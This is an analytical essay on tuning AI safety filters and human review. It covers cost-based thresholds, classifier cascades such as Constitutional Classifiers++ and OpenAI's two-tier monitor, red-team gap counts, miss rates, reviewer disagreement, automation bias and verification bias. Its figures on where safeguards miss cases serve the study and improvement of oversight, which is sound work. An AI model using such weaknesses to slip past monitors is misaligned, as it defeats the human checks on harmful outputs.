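For help with a weapon that could kill millions, any plausible C_miss is far higher than that. The cut-off might fall below one in a million, and nobody could check the filter's probabilities at that level without reviewing many millions of items. Calculating the cut-off from C_miss then gives little practical guidance. An operator can instead set a minimum recall and accept the resulting false flags, add a safety margin, or block a whole subject. Anthropic's launch settings for Fable 5, which sent most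 biology requests to a weaker model, look like a choice of this kind.

False flags, missed content and review also burden different people. A false flag wastes the user's time, a miss may injure someone who has never used the service, and the company pays the reviewers. A company that considers only its own expenses will probably buy too little review.

The harm from one error can also depend on earlier errors, although the rule adds up harm item by item. OpenAI argues in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that someone seeking a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about any single answer that gets past one safeguard. If so, the fiftieth miss for one account does more harm than the first, and the threshold should depend on the account's history. OpenAI can move an account to stricter blocking after repeated warning signs.

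An operator can also lower the cost of a false flag by giving users a fallback. The GPT-5.6 Sol safeguards for cybersecurity block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can create friction for harmless users, so it lets them easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. If such a retry cut the cost of a false flag from 1 to 0.2, the example's cut-off would fall from 1% to about 0.2%, and a review with a cost of 0.2 would no longer be worthwhile at any value of p. A good fallback therefore makes heavier blocking easier to justify and expert review less worthwhile.

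### When reviewers are scarce

The cheapest policy in the table needs 10,890 reviews a day. If an expert spends ten minutes on each, that is 1,815 hours of work, or about 227 experts on eight-hour shifts. Most services would have to leave many items unreviewed even though reviewing them would save more than it costs.

Which items to leave out of review depends on what happens to unreviewed items. If the service blocks them, a review is useful when it releases an acceptable item. In the example, about 98% of the outputs between the two thresholds are acceptable, compared with 59% of those above the higher threshold, so when there are too few reviewers, they should read the borderline outputs first. If the service leaves unreviewed items up, as social media platforms often do, a review is useful when it finds a bad item, so reviewers should start with the highest scores.

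Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, studied a system that uses two thresholds to decide clear cases automatically and send the rest to people. Their method searches for the pair of thresholds that performs best within a review budget. Maximizing the number of correct decisions treats misses and false flags as equally bad, so reviewers should see the items whose probability p of being content the filter should catch is closest to 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, a review is most valuable when p is 0.01.

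In simulations of 10,000 items, Muric and Minton found that precision rose sharply with a little review and then levelled off, while recall improved more gradually. When people reviewed 20% of items, the best achievable F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.93. Further review brought smaller and smaller gains.

The simulation's numbers would not apply to a chatbot. About half its items came from the "bad" class, compared with one in a thousand in the example above, and reviewing 20% of a million outputs would mean 200,000 reviews a day. It also assumed that reviewers made no mistakes and that the probabilities were accurate. The method was also tested on a working system that matches database records, where it reached an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of items reviewed. But there were no correct labels for those records, and the test treated the system's own probabilities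 as true.

### The price of recall on a social network

Better data exist for hate speech. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, began with the 375 million public tweets and retweets from one day in September 2022. Native speakers labelled 540,000 sampled tweets, and about 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

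No threshold on the tested classifiers gave both high precision and high recall. Much of the difficulty came from offensive tweets that did not attack a protected group, which made up 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of scores. The scores still ranked the tweets usefully, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2%. By these averages, a reviewer who read only the tweets in that top 3.2% would find one hateful tweet in every 22.

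Tonneau and colleagues then simulated moderators who read from the top of the list. The number of tweets they can review in a day is

moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet

If each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour and each tweet needs three reviewers, 1,000 moderators can review about 267,000 tweets in an eight-hour day. The ranking combined each tweet's hatefulness score with its early engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes), so that moderators saw the fastest-spreading tweets sooner. With the staffing the platform later reported, this ranking would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate, measured by engagement, across six languages.

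Doing much better is possible but expensive. The simulation gave these costs for eight languages together, as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion:

| Target | Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators | Share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Reach 80% recall | 3 | 100 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% |
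| Reach 80% recall | 1 | 200 | 4,442 | 2.8% |

Preventing a given share of exposure to hateful tweets costs about half as much as catching the same share of the tweets, because engagement is so unequal. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no early engagement, and the top 11% accounted for 80% of it. The two goals differ much less in the number of moderators they require than in cost. Most of the extra money is spent on English, where the assumed wage is highest and the cost rises from 1.3% to 8.2% of revenue.

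The assumptions about review speed change the estimated cost sixfold, which is more than the choice of target does. Tonneau and colleagues call their main estimate a conservative upper bound because platforms rarely use three reviewers per tweet. But the estimate covers only wages, not training or management, and it assumes that moderators act soon after a tweet appears and remove every hateful tweet they review.

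They conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, and they compare the cost of preventing it with possible fines. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would cost 1.3% of revenue, far below that limit. The cost for all eight languages, 7.9%, is also below the limit, but the difference is not statistically significant. The comparison shows that a platform could afford the work, but whether it would save money depends on how often regulators impose fines that large.

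Ranking items by audience saves a chatbot operator less review work, since most answers have one reader. The recall figures are therefore probably the better guide for chatbots. An expert also cannot read 100 virology transcripts an hour. Ranking by the severity of the possible harm might save some of the work instead.

Reviewers also need spare capacity. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) simulated Facebook's review queues and moved one queue to a different group of reviewers. This raised the workload by 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, while the available reviewer time stayed at 1,660 hours. As a result, the average wait for a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds. An operator who lowers a threshold until reviewers are fully occupied can therefore cause long delays, which matter most if the service holds back an answer until reviewers decide.

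### Cascades

A service can have software do most of the second checks. In a cascade, a filter that uses little compute screens everything and escalates suspicious items to a more accurate filter that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the foundational work to Viola and Jones, whose 2001 system for detecting objects in images discarded the vast majority of negative examples with a check that used little compute.

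The low-compute filter can have a high false-flag rate because its false flags use computing time but don't block anyone. Suppose it escalates 99% of the example's bad outputs and 10% of the acceptable ones, or 100,890 in all. If the high-compute filter then flags 90% of the bad outputs it receives and 1% of the acceptable ones, the cascade flags 891 bad outputs and 999 acceptable ones. The cascade then has 89.1% recall and a false-flag rate of 0.1%, and the high-compute filter runs on only about a tenth of the traffic.

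The result is somewhat optimistic because the acceptable outputs that reach the second filter are the ones that look most like bad outputs, so it would probably flag more than 1% of them. The second filter also never receives the ten bad outputs that the first filter let through, so the cascade's recall cannot exceed 99%.

One way to choose what to escalate is to set a margin around the lightweight filter's threshold. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a wider margin reduces missed content but takes more computation. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 means escalating outputs that score from 0.10 to 0.20. A margin of 0.15 means escalating everything from 0 to 0.30, and processing those outputs takes up most of the running time.

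The cheap filter's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to which items to escalate, because the costly check may do no better on some of the uncertain items. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small model to predict how much the costly check would improve the cheap filter's score, and escalated items based on that prediction. Across four safety datasets, this did better than escalating uncertain items over much of the range of budgets. It also found items worth escalating in groups where the costly check was worse than the cheap filter on average.

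### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail a working cascade of filters that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter that uses more compute is a language model that reads each answer together with its request.

In an early version, the team set the high-compute filter's threshold so that on its own it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They set the low-compute filter's threshold so that it caught the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's attack tests. With this approach, the operator decides how many flags on ordinary conversations are tolerable and gets as much recall as possible within that limit, without having to decide how harmful a miss is.

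The early version escalated about 10% of traffic. Its cheap filter cost about a third as much as the costly one for the same amount of traffic, but it ran on everything, so it accounted for about 77% of the total cost. To save more, the team replaced it with a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activations that the generating model already produces. The final version escalates about 5.5% of traffic and decides those cases using a weighted average of the probe's score and the costly filter's score.

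The average also let through fewer attacks than either the probe or the compute-intensive filter alone when the flag rate on WildChat was held at 0.1%. The probe and the filter make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. The gain may be slightly overstated, because Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same data they used to test the combination.

The study compared four systems. A "serious gap" here is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

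| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Serious gaps found | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Costly filter on all traffic | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Early cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The final cascade also had the lowest rate of serious gaps, but it had one where the early cascade would have had about two in the same number of attempts, and that difference is too small to show that the final cascade is safer. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between systems.

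The 0.050% comes from a shadow run on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow run, a filter normally scores live traffic without blocking anything. The original system, published in 2025, flagged 0.38% of requests, or 3,800 per million. At 0.050%, the number falls to 500, a drop of 87%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the previous-generation system in the table, which flagged 0.073%. The final cascade flags more traffic than the early one did.

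All of these rates count correct and false flags together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused. The difference hardly affects the false-flag rate, which cannot be much above 0.05% if nearly all traffic is harmless, but it matters much more for precision, the share of flags that are correct. At 0.05%, a filter flags 500 of a million requests. If 100 of the million broke the rule and the filter caught them all, 20% of its flags would be correct. If only five broke the rule and it caught them all, 1% would be correct.

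Scientists may face more false flags than the average user, as with Fable 5's fallbacks. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe, tested on its own, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did. They do not give the final cascade's rate for such requests, so a chemist could have far more than one in 2,000 requests blocked.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

In OpenAI's cascade, a topic classifier passes biology, chemistry and cybersecurity conversations to a slower "safety reasoner". The classifier only has to recognise the subject, which is easier than looking for signs of harm from the start, as Anthropic's probe does. A harmless-looking request should still reach the reasoner if its subject is clear. But every ordinary biology question goes there too, so the share escalated depends on what users talk about.

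For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives the recall of the whole cascade:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

In biology, the cascade caught considerably more cases than either the prompt check or the answer check alone, which suggests that the two checks catch different cases. In cybersecurity, the prompt check added less than one percentage point to the share caught by the answer check. The cascade missed about one in five cybersecurity cases and one in twenty biology cases.

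The test set was deliberately difficult, mixing borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples, so recall on ordinary violations could be higher. OpenAI doesn't report a false-flag rate with these figures, so the cascade's position on the curve is unknown. Anthropic reports a flag rate but no recall on live traffic. The published numbers therefore aren't enough to tell which company's cascade is better.

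OpenAI kept the same two tiers for GPT-6 Astra, and an outside test of that model measured both missed content and false flags. On SecureBio's BioTIER prompts, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These figures include the model's own refusals, so they don't isolate the effect of any change in threshold.

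On the example's million outputs, the change would catch 167 more bad ones and add about 37,000 false flags, or 221 for each extra catch. At a C_miss of 99, the added false flags would outweigh the extra catches. But BioTIER's harmless prompts are unusually hard to classify, so the increase in false flags on ordinary traffic should be much smaller, and few people would consider a miss involving biological weapons only as bad as 99 blocked questions.

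## How reliable an expert's verdict is

Reviewers make mistakes and disagree with each other, although the cost comparison above assumed that they are always right. When most flags are false, even a low rate of reviewer error can badly mislead an operator about how well its filter works.

A reviewer's verdict can serve as the correct answer only if the reviewer knows both the subject and the rule. A virologist who has never read Anthropic's rules for its biology filter can judge whether an answer is dangerous, but not whether the rules cover it. The reviewer also needs enough context and has to reach the verdict independently of the filter, because a verdict copied from the filter's score cannot be used to find the filter's mistakes.

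Missing context can make an item impossible to judge. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, rechecked 500 comments that Google's trained raters had judged, but without seeing the surrounding page, as the raters had. Of 100 comments the raters had found acceptable, the researchers agreed about 77, thought 8 broke a rule and could not decide about 15. "Shoot that dirtbag horse!", for example, could be a threat or a remark about a video game. The researchers had no training in applying the policies, so some of the 8 may be their own mistakes.

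### Why reviewers disagree

Suppose two virologists review the flagged answer about the vaccine strain, and one upholds the flag while the other overturns it. One of them may have missed a sentence near the end of a long transcript, in which case a second reading would fix the mistake.

Alternatively, the rule may be unclear. Perhaps it exempts educational material but doesn't specify whether a full laboratory protocol from a textbook counts. More readings would then only produce more split verdicts, so someone has to rewrite the rule.

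The virologists may also agree on what the answer says and what the rule means, but differ on how much the answer would help someone with no laboratory experience. Neither side has made a mistake. The operator should record the disagreement, because recording only the majority verdict would make a contested case look clear.

An operator can often tell why two reviewers disagreed by asking each to note the passage and the clause of the rule that decided their verdict. If one cites a passage that the other never noticed, the disagreement was probably due to an oversight. If they cite the same passage but read the clause differently, the rule needs clearer wording. If they agree on both, they probably differ in judgement.

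### Measuring agreement

The share of items on which two reviewers agree can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other, because they will often agree by chance. Suppose two experts review the same 100 flagged answers, and each confirms 90 of the flags at random. They would still be expected to agree on about 82 of the answers.

| | B upholds | B overturns | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
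| A upholds | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A overturns | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The experts agreed on 88 of the 100 answers, but on 84 of those, no expert upheld the flag. At least one expert upheld the flag on 16 answers, and they agreed on only 4 of those.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

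If each expert upheld 10% of the flags at random, both would uphold 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both would overturn 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the experts had each upheld half of the flags and still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

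The same gap appears in real data. For *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged 100 simulated counselling dialogues without seeing a language model's ratings. The model agreed with the experts 78–87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39. The paper calls this strong alignment, but those kappas count as "fair" on the scale it uses.

Calculating kappa for each criterion, and not only for the overall verdict, can also help an operator find which part of a rule to rewrite. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three language models judged chatbot answers to users showing signs of psychosis. Their average kappa with the human consensus was 0.66, but for single criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

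High agreement does not make verdicts correct, since two reviewers who misread a rule in the same way will have a kappa of 1.

### Clinicians reviewing chatbot answers

For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot answers in serious mental health situations. Pairs of experts agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. The experts judged that GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o.

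OpenAI does not give a kappa. Agreement of 71–77% would mean a kappa of 0.42–0.54 if the experts had found half of the answers desirable, but only 0.09–0.28 if they had found 80% desirable. The improvement over GPT-4o is probably large enough to hold despite this much disagreement, but any single verdict is weak evidence that an answer is right or wrong.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) examined why experts disagree. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models on eight factors, using the same instructions. Their reliability (intraclass correlation) was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 that the paper treats as the usual minimum. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

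Some raters scored consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, whereas random mistakes would tend to cancel out. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the user engaged, and the third gave weight to the user's culture. An average of their scores would match none of these views, and adding more raters would not remove the disagreement.

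A second study of suicide risk found much better agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians each rated the same 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.77. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 75% of cases, and nearly all the rest were two-to-one splits. The rater with a doctorate in psychology was in the minority in only 7 of those 113 splits, compared with about 38 expected by chance.

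The form probably explains much of the difference. It is easier to agree on whether a chatbot asked a question than on how good its answer was. Bentley and colleagues also trained the clinicians beforehand and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. But all six clinicians in the study worked for the same company, which may have made their views more alike. A detailed form also hides some disagreements, because the people who write it have already decided what a good answer contains.

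For a biology filter, this suggests first asking reviewers about things they can point to in the text, such as whether an answer gives quantities or fixes a failed step, and then asking whether the answer would give meaningful help. Experts will probably still disagree about how to answer that final question.

### How mistakes distort measured precision

In the shared example, the filter flags 900 outputs that break the rule and 9,990 that don't. Suppose experts review all the flagged outputs and mistakenly uphold 5% of the false flags and overturn 10% of the correct ones.

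| | Upheld | Overturned | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breaks the rule | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Acceptable | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 1,310 | about 9,580 | 10,890 |

The experts are right about 95% of the time, yet about 38% of the flags they uphold are on acceptable items. The operator would calculate a precision of 12% (1,310 ÷ 10,890), when the true figure is 8%. Experts' decisions to overturn a flag are far more reliable, since fewer than 1% of the overturned flags were correct.

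The same experts' errors would matter much less with a more precise filter. At the higher threshold from the previous section, the filter flags 700 bad outputs and 999 acceptable ones. The experts would uphold about 680 of these flags, and only 7% of the upheld flags would be on acceptable outputs. The measured precision would be 40%, compared with the true 41%.

Most of the expert's mistakes are among the upheld flags, so the operator can send only those to a second expert. This adds about 1,310 reviews, or 12%. If the second expert has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently, about 754 flags survive both reviews, and only 3% of those are on acceptable content. However, the second expert overturns another 81 correct flags, so a third opinion on split verdicts may be worthwhile. The calculation works for slips, but if the first expert upheld a flag because the rule was unclear,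 the second may well make the same mistake.

When the error rates are known, the operator can correct the measured precision without more reviews. Let P be the true precision, f the share of false flags that experts wrongly uphold and m the share of correct flags that they wrongly overturn. Then:

measured precision = P × (1 − m) + (1 − P) × f

Solving for P gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

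P = (measured precision − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

Here, (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) gives about 8%, the true value.

The operator can estimate f and m by slipping items with known answers into the queue. But the corrected precision depends heavily on f, which a small test does not measure well. If experts wrongly upheld 10 of 200 acceptable test items, the estimate of f would be 5%, but the real rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. The corrected precision could then be anywhere from about 10% down to 4%. The correction applies only to the total and can't identify which verdicts are wrong. Where experts hold different but defensible views, there is no known answer to measure their errors against.

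### Experts, generalists and language models

*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) compared two pools of Google's video reviewers, 150 experts and 400 generalists. One expert and two generalists reviewed each video independently, and the researchers treated the expert's decision as correct. The experts had a long record of better decisions. They also had no fixed productivity targets, so they could spend longer on each video, which may explain some of their advantage.

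The researchers then gave reviewers hints from a model about which parts of a video might break a rule. The first version plotted the model's scores along the video's timeline. On ordinary traffic, it raised the generalists' precision by 9.8% and their recall by 1.4% compared with reviewing without hints. The second version marked specific segments that reviewers could accept or reject, and raised precision by a further 10% and recall by 5.6%.

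Reviewers accepted 35% of the segments the model suggested, close to the 40% precision the researchers had tuned it for. Deodhar and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were checking the suggestions and not just accepting them, but it is weak evidence, because reviewers could accept about the right number and still choose the wrong ones. Stronger evidence is that 56% of the segments reviewers submitted did not overlap with any suggestion.

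Thomas and colleagues tested five ways to combine a language model with human raters. They used 40,000 comments that Google's raters had judged to violate one of four policies and 10,000 they had judged acceptable. They tested the first four ways in simulated queues where half the comments were violations, and the fifth with raters at work.

| Arrangement | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
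| Pre-filtering | Removes clearly acceptable items before people see them | Removed 55–98% of acceptable comments while passing on 99% of violations |
| Rapid escalation | Acts on clear violations without waiting for a person | Caught 49–99.7% of violations at about 95% precision |
| Autonomous rating | Decides every item | Matched the raters 90–98% of the time |
| Validation | Rates the same items as a person, and disagreements go to more people | Disagreed with the raters on 7.4% of decisions |
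| Assistance | Highlights words that may break a rule | Raised the raters' recall by 9 percentage points and precision by 11 |

The validation test also gives a rough idea of how often trained raters make mistakes. The researchers rechecked 400 of the disagreements between the raters and the model. Depending on the policy, they sided with the raters in 43–52% of cases and with the model in 34–49%, and they lacked the context to decide the rest. If those proportions hold for all the disagreements, the raters were wrong in about 3% of all decisions. The real figure could be higher, because this method can't find mistakes that the model and the rater both made. The models were versions of Google's PaLM 2 from 2023, and current models should be right more often when they disagree with raters.

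The assistance result comes from a live queue, which makes it more realistic, but the study design was weak. The raters had volunteered for the feature, and the researchers compared two weeks with highlights to the two weeks before, so part of the gain may have come from practice or a change in the comments. Review time did not change significantly.

### When reviewers can see the filter's opinion

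Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by showing 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and 46% for very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the effect may differ in size with a real system.

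*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller study that is closer to the case of a false flag. Nine readers examined brain scans, some of which an AI system had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each group gave only 30 readings per condition, so the study cannot show that false marks don't sway experts, and the mammography result suggests that they do.

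People sometimes defer to a machine even when they have judged the facts correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who had put a scan in the right category still changed the patient's recommended treatment to fit a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases. Recording a reviewer's findings separately from the final verdict would at least expose such cases.

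The mix of items in the queue can also influence reviewers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists 758 old scans, half of them from women with cancer.

| | Recall | False-flag rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 14% |

The researchers think the radiologists noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to call a scan suspicious. The original readers also had more information about each patient, which could explain part of the difference. The AI system had been set for ordinary screening, and using it moved the radiologists back towards its balance between missed cancers and false alarms. With the system, they found 16 cancers they had missed before, but missed 39 they had found before.

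In the example, violations are about 80 times as common among flagged outputs as in all traffic, so experts who see only flagged outputs may become too ready to uphold flags. Seeing many false flags could instead make them too ready to overturn. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes algorithm aversion, in which people stop trusting a system after seeing it make mistakes. An expert who has just overturned eleven flags in a row may not read the twelfth very carefully.

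When reviewers see a model's suggestions, their verdicts also become a poor test of that model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label quotes from community discussions. The majority vote included only 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when workers had not seen them, but 81–87% when other workers had. GPT-4's measured performance (its F1 score) rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels were the same. When the suggestions were already filled in, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers gave rose from 8% to 38%. High agreement among reviewers who have all seen the filter's score may therefore mean only that they all followed it.

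*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results. People checked default judgments, which courts issue against a party who does not respond, with help from an AI assistant. They caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its bad advice. But the assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement they checked, so trusting it was usually sensible, unlike trusting a filter whose flags are wrong eleven times out of twelve.

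### Blind review

The simplest way to keep the filter from influencing a reviewer is to hide its score and reasons until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled text in several languages and saw a model's labels only after judging the text themselves. An expert then settled the disagreements. In several cases the model's output pointed to something the annotators had overlooked, so showing it afterwards can catch mistakes without affecting the first verdict. An operator that keeps the verdicts from before and after this step can use the first to evaluate the filter and the second to decide what happens to the item.

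Full blinding requires hiding the score and mixing some unflagged items into the queue, so that reviewers can't assume everything in it was flagged.

Operators who want to help reviewers with long transcripts can show them evidence without a conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested nine forms of AI assistance on people fact-checking sentences written by a language model. When the assistant's own judgement was correct, showing only its search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79%. When its judgement was wrong, showing this evidence did not lower their accuracy. Showing the judgement and its reasoning helped more when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence stopped helping, and adding the assistant's judgement and confidence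 to the evidence and reasoning made them less accurate overall.

Another option is for the AI to give the reviewer arguments for several conclusions. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal posts under the right section of German law. When the AI was wrong, 46% of those who saw a single suggestion chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments for and against several sections. When the AI was right, the median time was 204 seconds with a single suggestion and 236 with the arguments. The most damaging mistakes were plausible ones, in which the AI suggested a closely related section. A filter is likely to make the same kind of mistake on the borderline items that reach an expert.

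None of these experiments involved specialists reviewing flagged chatbot answers about biology or cybersecurity. But the radiology studies suggest that expertise does not reliably keep people from being swayed by a wrong suggestion, and hiding a score from reviewers has very little downside, so blind review is a sensible default.

### Fatigue and exposure

Second readings, test items and blind review all take up the time of experts, who are already scarce, and working them harder makes their verdicts worse. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) cite research in which heavy workloads impaired moderators' attention and judgement, so that they concentrated on some kinds of bad content and became less sensitive to others. An expert's error rate may therefore be higher late in a long shift than on a short test.

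Repeated exposure to disturbing material also limits how much a person can review. Conversations about suicide or abuse can be upsetting, while biology transcripts rarely are. The clinicians who rated simulated suicidal conversations for Bentley and colleagues had access to mental health support. When automation handles the clear cases, a higher share of the cases people review are difficult, and people probably make errors on those at a higher rate.

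## What a review of flagged items alone cannot show

Suppose experts review all 10,890 flagged outputs in the shared example and make no mistakes. They uphold 900 flags and overturn 9,990, so the operator learns the filter's precision but not its recall. Recall is 90% if the filter missed 100 other bad outputs, and about 9% if it missed 9,000. The experts' verdicts would be identical in both cases, because all the missed content is among the 989,110 outputs that nobody reviewed.

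The operator can still estimate the false-flag rate quite accurately, at about 1% in both cases, because nearly all outputs are acceptable. The operator can also use the verdicts to count how many of the 900 correct flags a higher threshold would lose. But the verdicts include thousands of false flags and no misses, so an operator who relies on them has plenty of evidence for loosening the filter and none for tightening it.

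### Verification bias and selective labels

In medicine this problem is called verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal screening test, so they seldom find out whether a normal result was wrong. Begg and Greenes described the problem and a correction for it in a 1983 paper, "Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias". *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

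*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. The Begg and Greenes correction assumes that the other patients in each row have cancer at the same rate as those who had a biopsy. That gives 67 cancers in the first row (50 ÷ 75 × 100) and 50 in the second (5 ÷ 40 × 400). On this assumption, the scan caught 67 of about 117 cancers, a recall of 57%.

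The corrected recall depends heavily on the five cancers in the second row. It would have been 77% if the biopsies had found only two, and 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected recall of 100%, which a single missed case would have lowered to 70%.

An operator who reviews only flagged outputs cannot apply the correction, because it requires expert review of some unflagged outputs. The uncorrected recall is always 100% (900 out of 900 here), however bad the filter is, because it counts only the violations that the filter flagged.

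Computer scientists call a closely related difficulty the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper of that name by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases him. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail in this setting, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. Such corrections commonly require overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) includes overlap among its assumptions. Reviewing only outputs that pass a threshold breaks this condition, because outputs below the threshold have no chance of getting a label.

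A filter's operator has an advantage over a court because an expert can read an unflagged answer if the service has kept it, while nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The main obstacles are cost and privacy limits, such as Microsoft's restrictions on what its reviewers can open.

### Sampling the unflagged outputs

An operator can estimate the number of misses by having experts review an audit sample, chosen at random from all outputs. In the example, the flagged outputs already have verdicts, so only the unflagged ones need sampling. About one in 9,900 unflagged outputs is a miss, for a total of 100.

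A random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.1 misses on average. About nine times in ten it would contain none. That result is consistent with any total from zero to nearly 3,000 misses, and so with a recall as low as 23%. If the sample contained one miss, the operator would estimate 989 misses in total and a recall of 48%, far below the true 90%.

Finding ten misses takes about 99,000 reviews on average. Even then, the total number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 184, which means a recall of 83–95%. Reviewer error is also a much bigger problem among unflagged outputs than among flagged ones. At the 5% error rate used earlier, experts would wrongly mark about 4,900 acceptable outputs as misses while finding ten real ones, so every apparent miss needs several more independent reviews.

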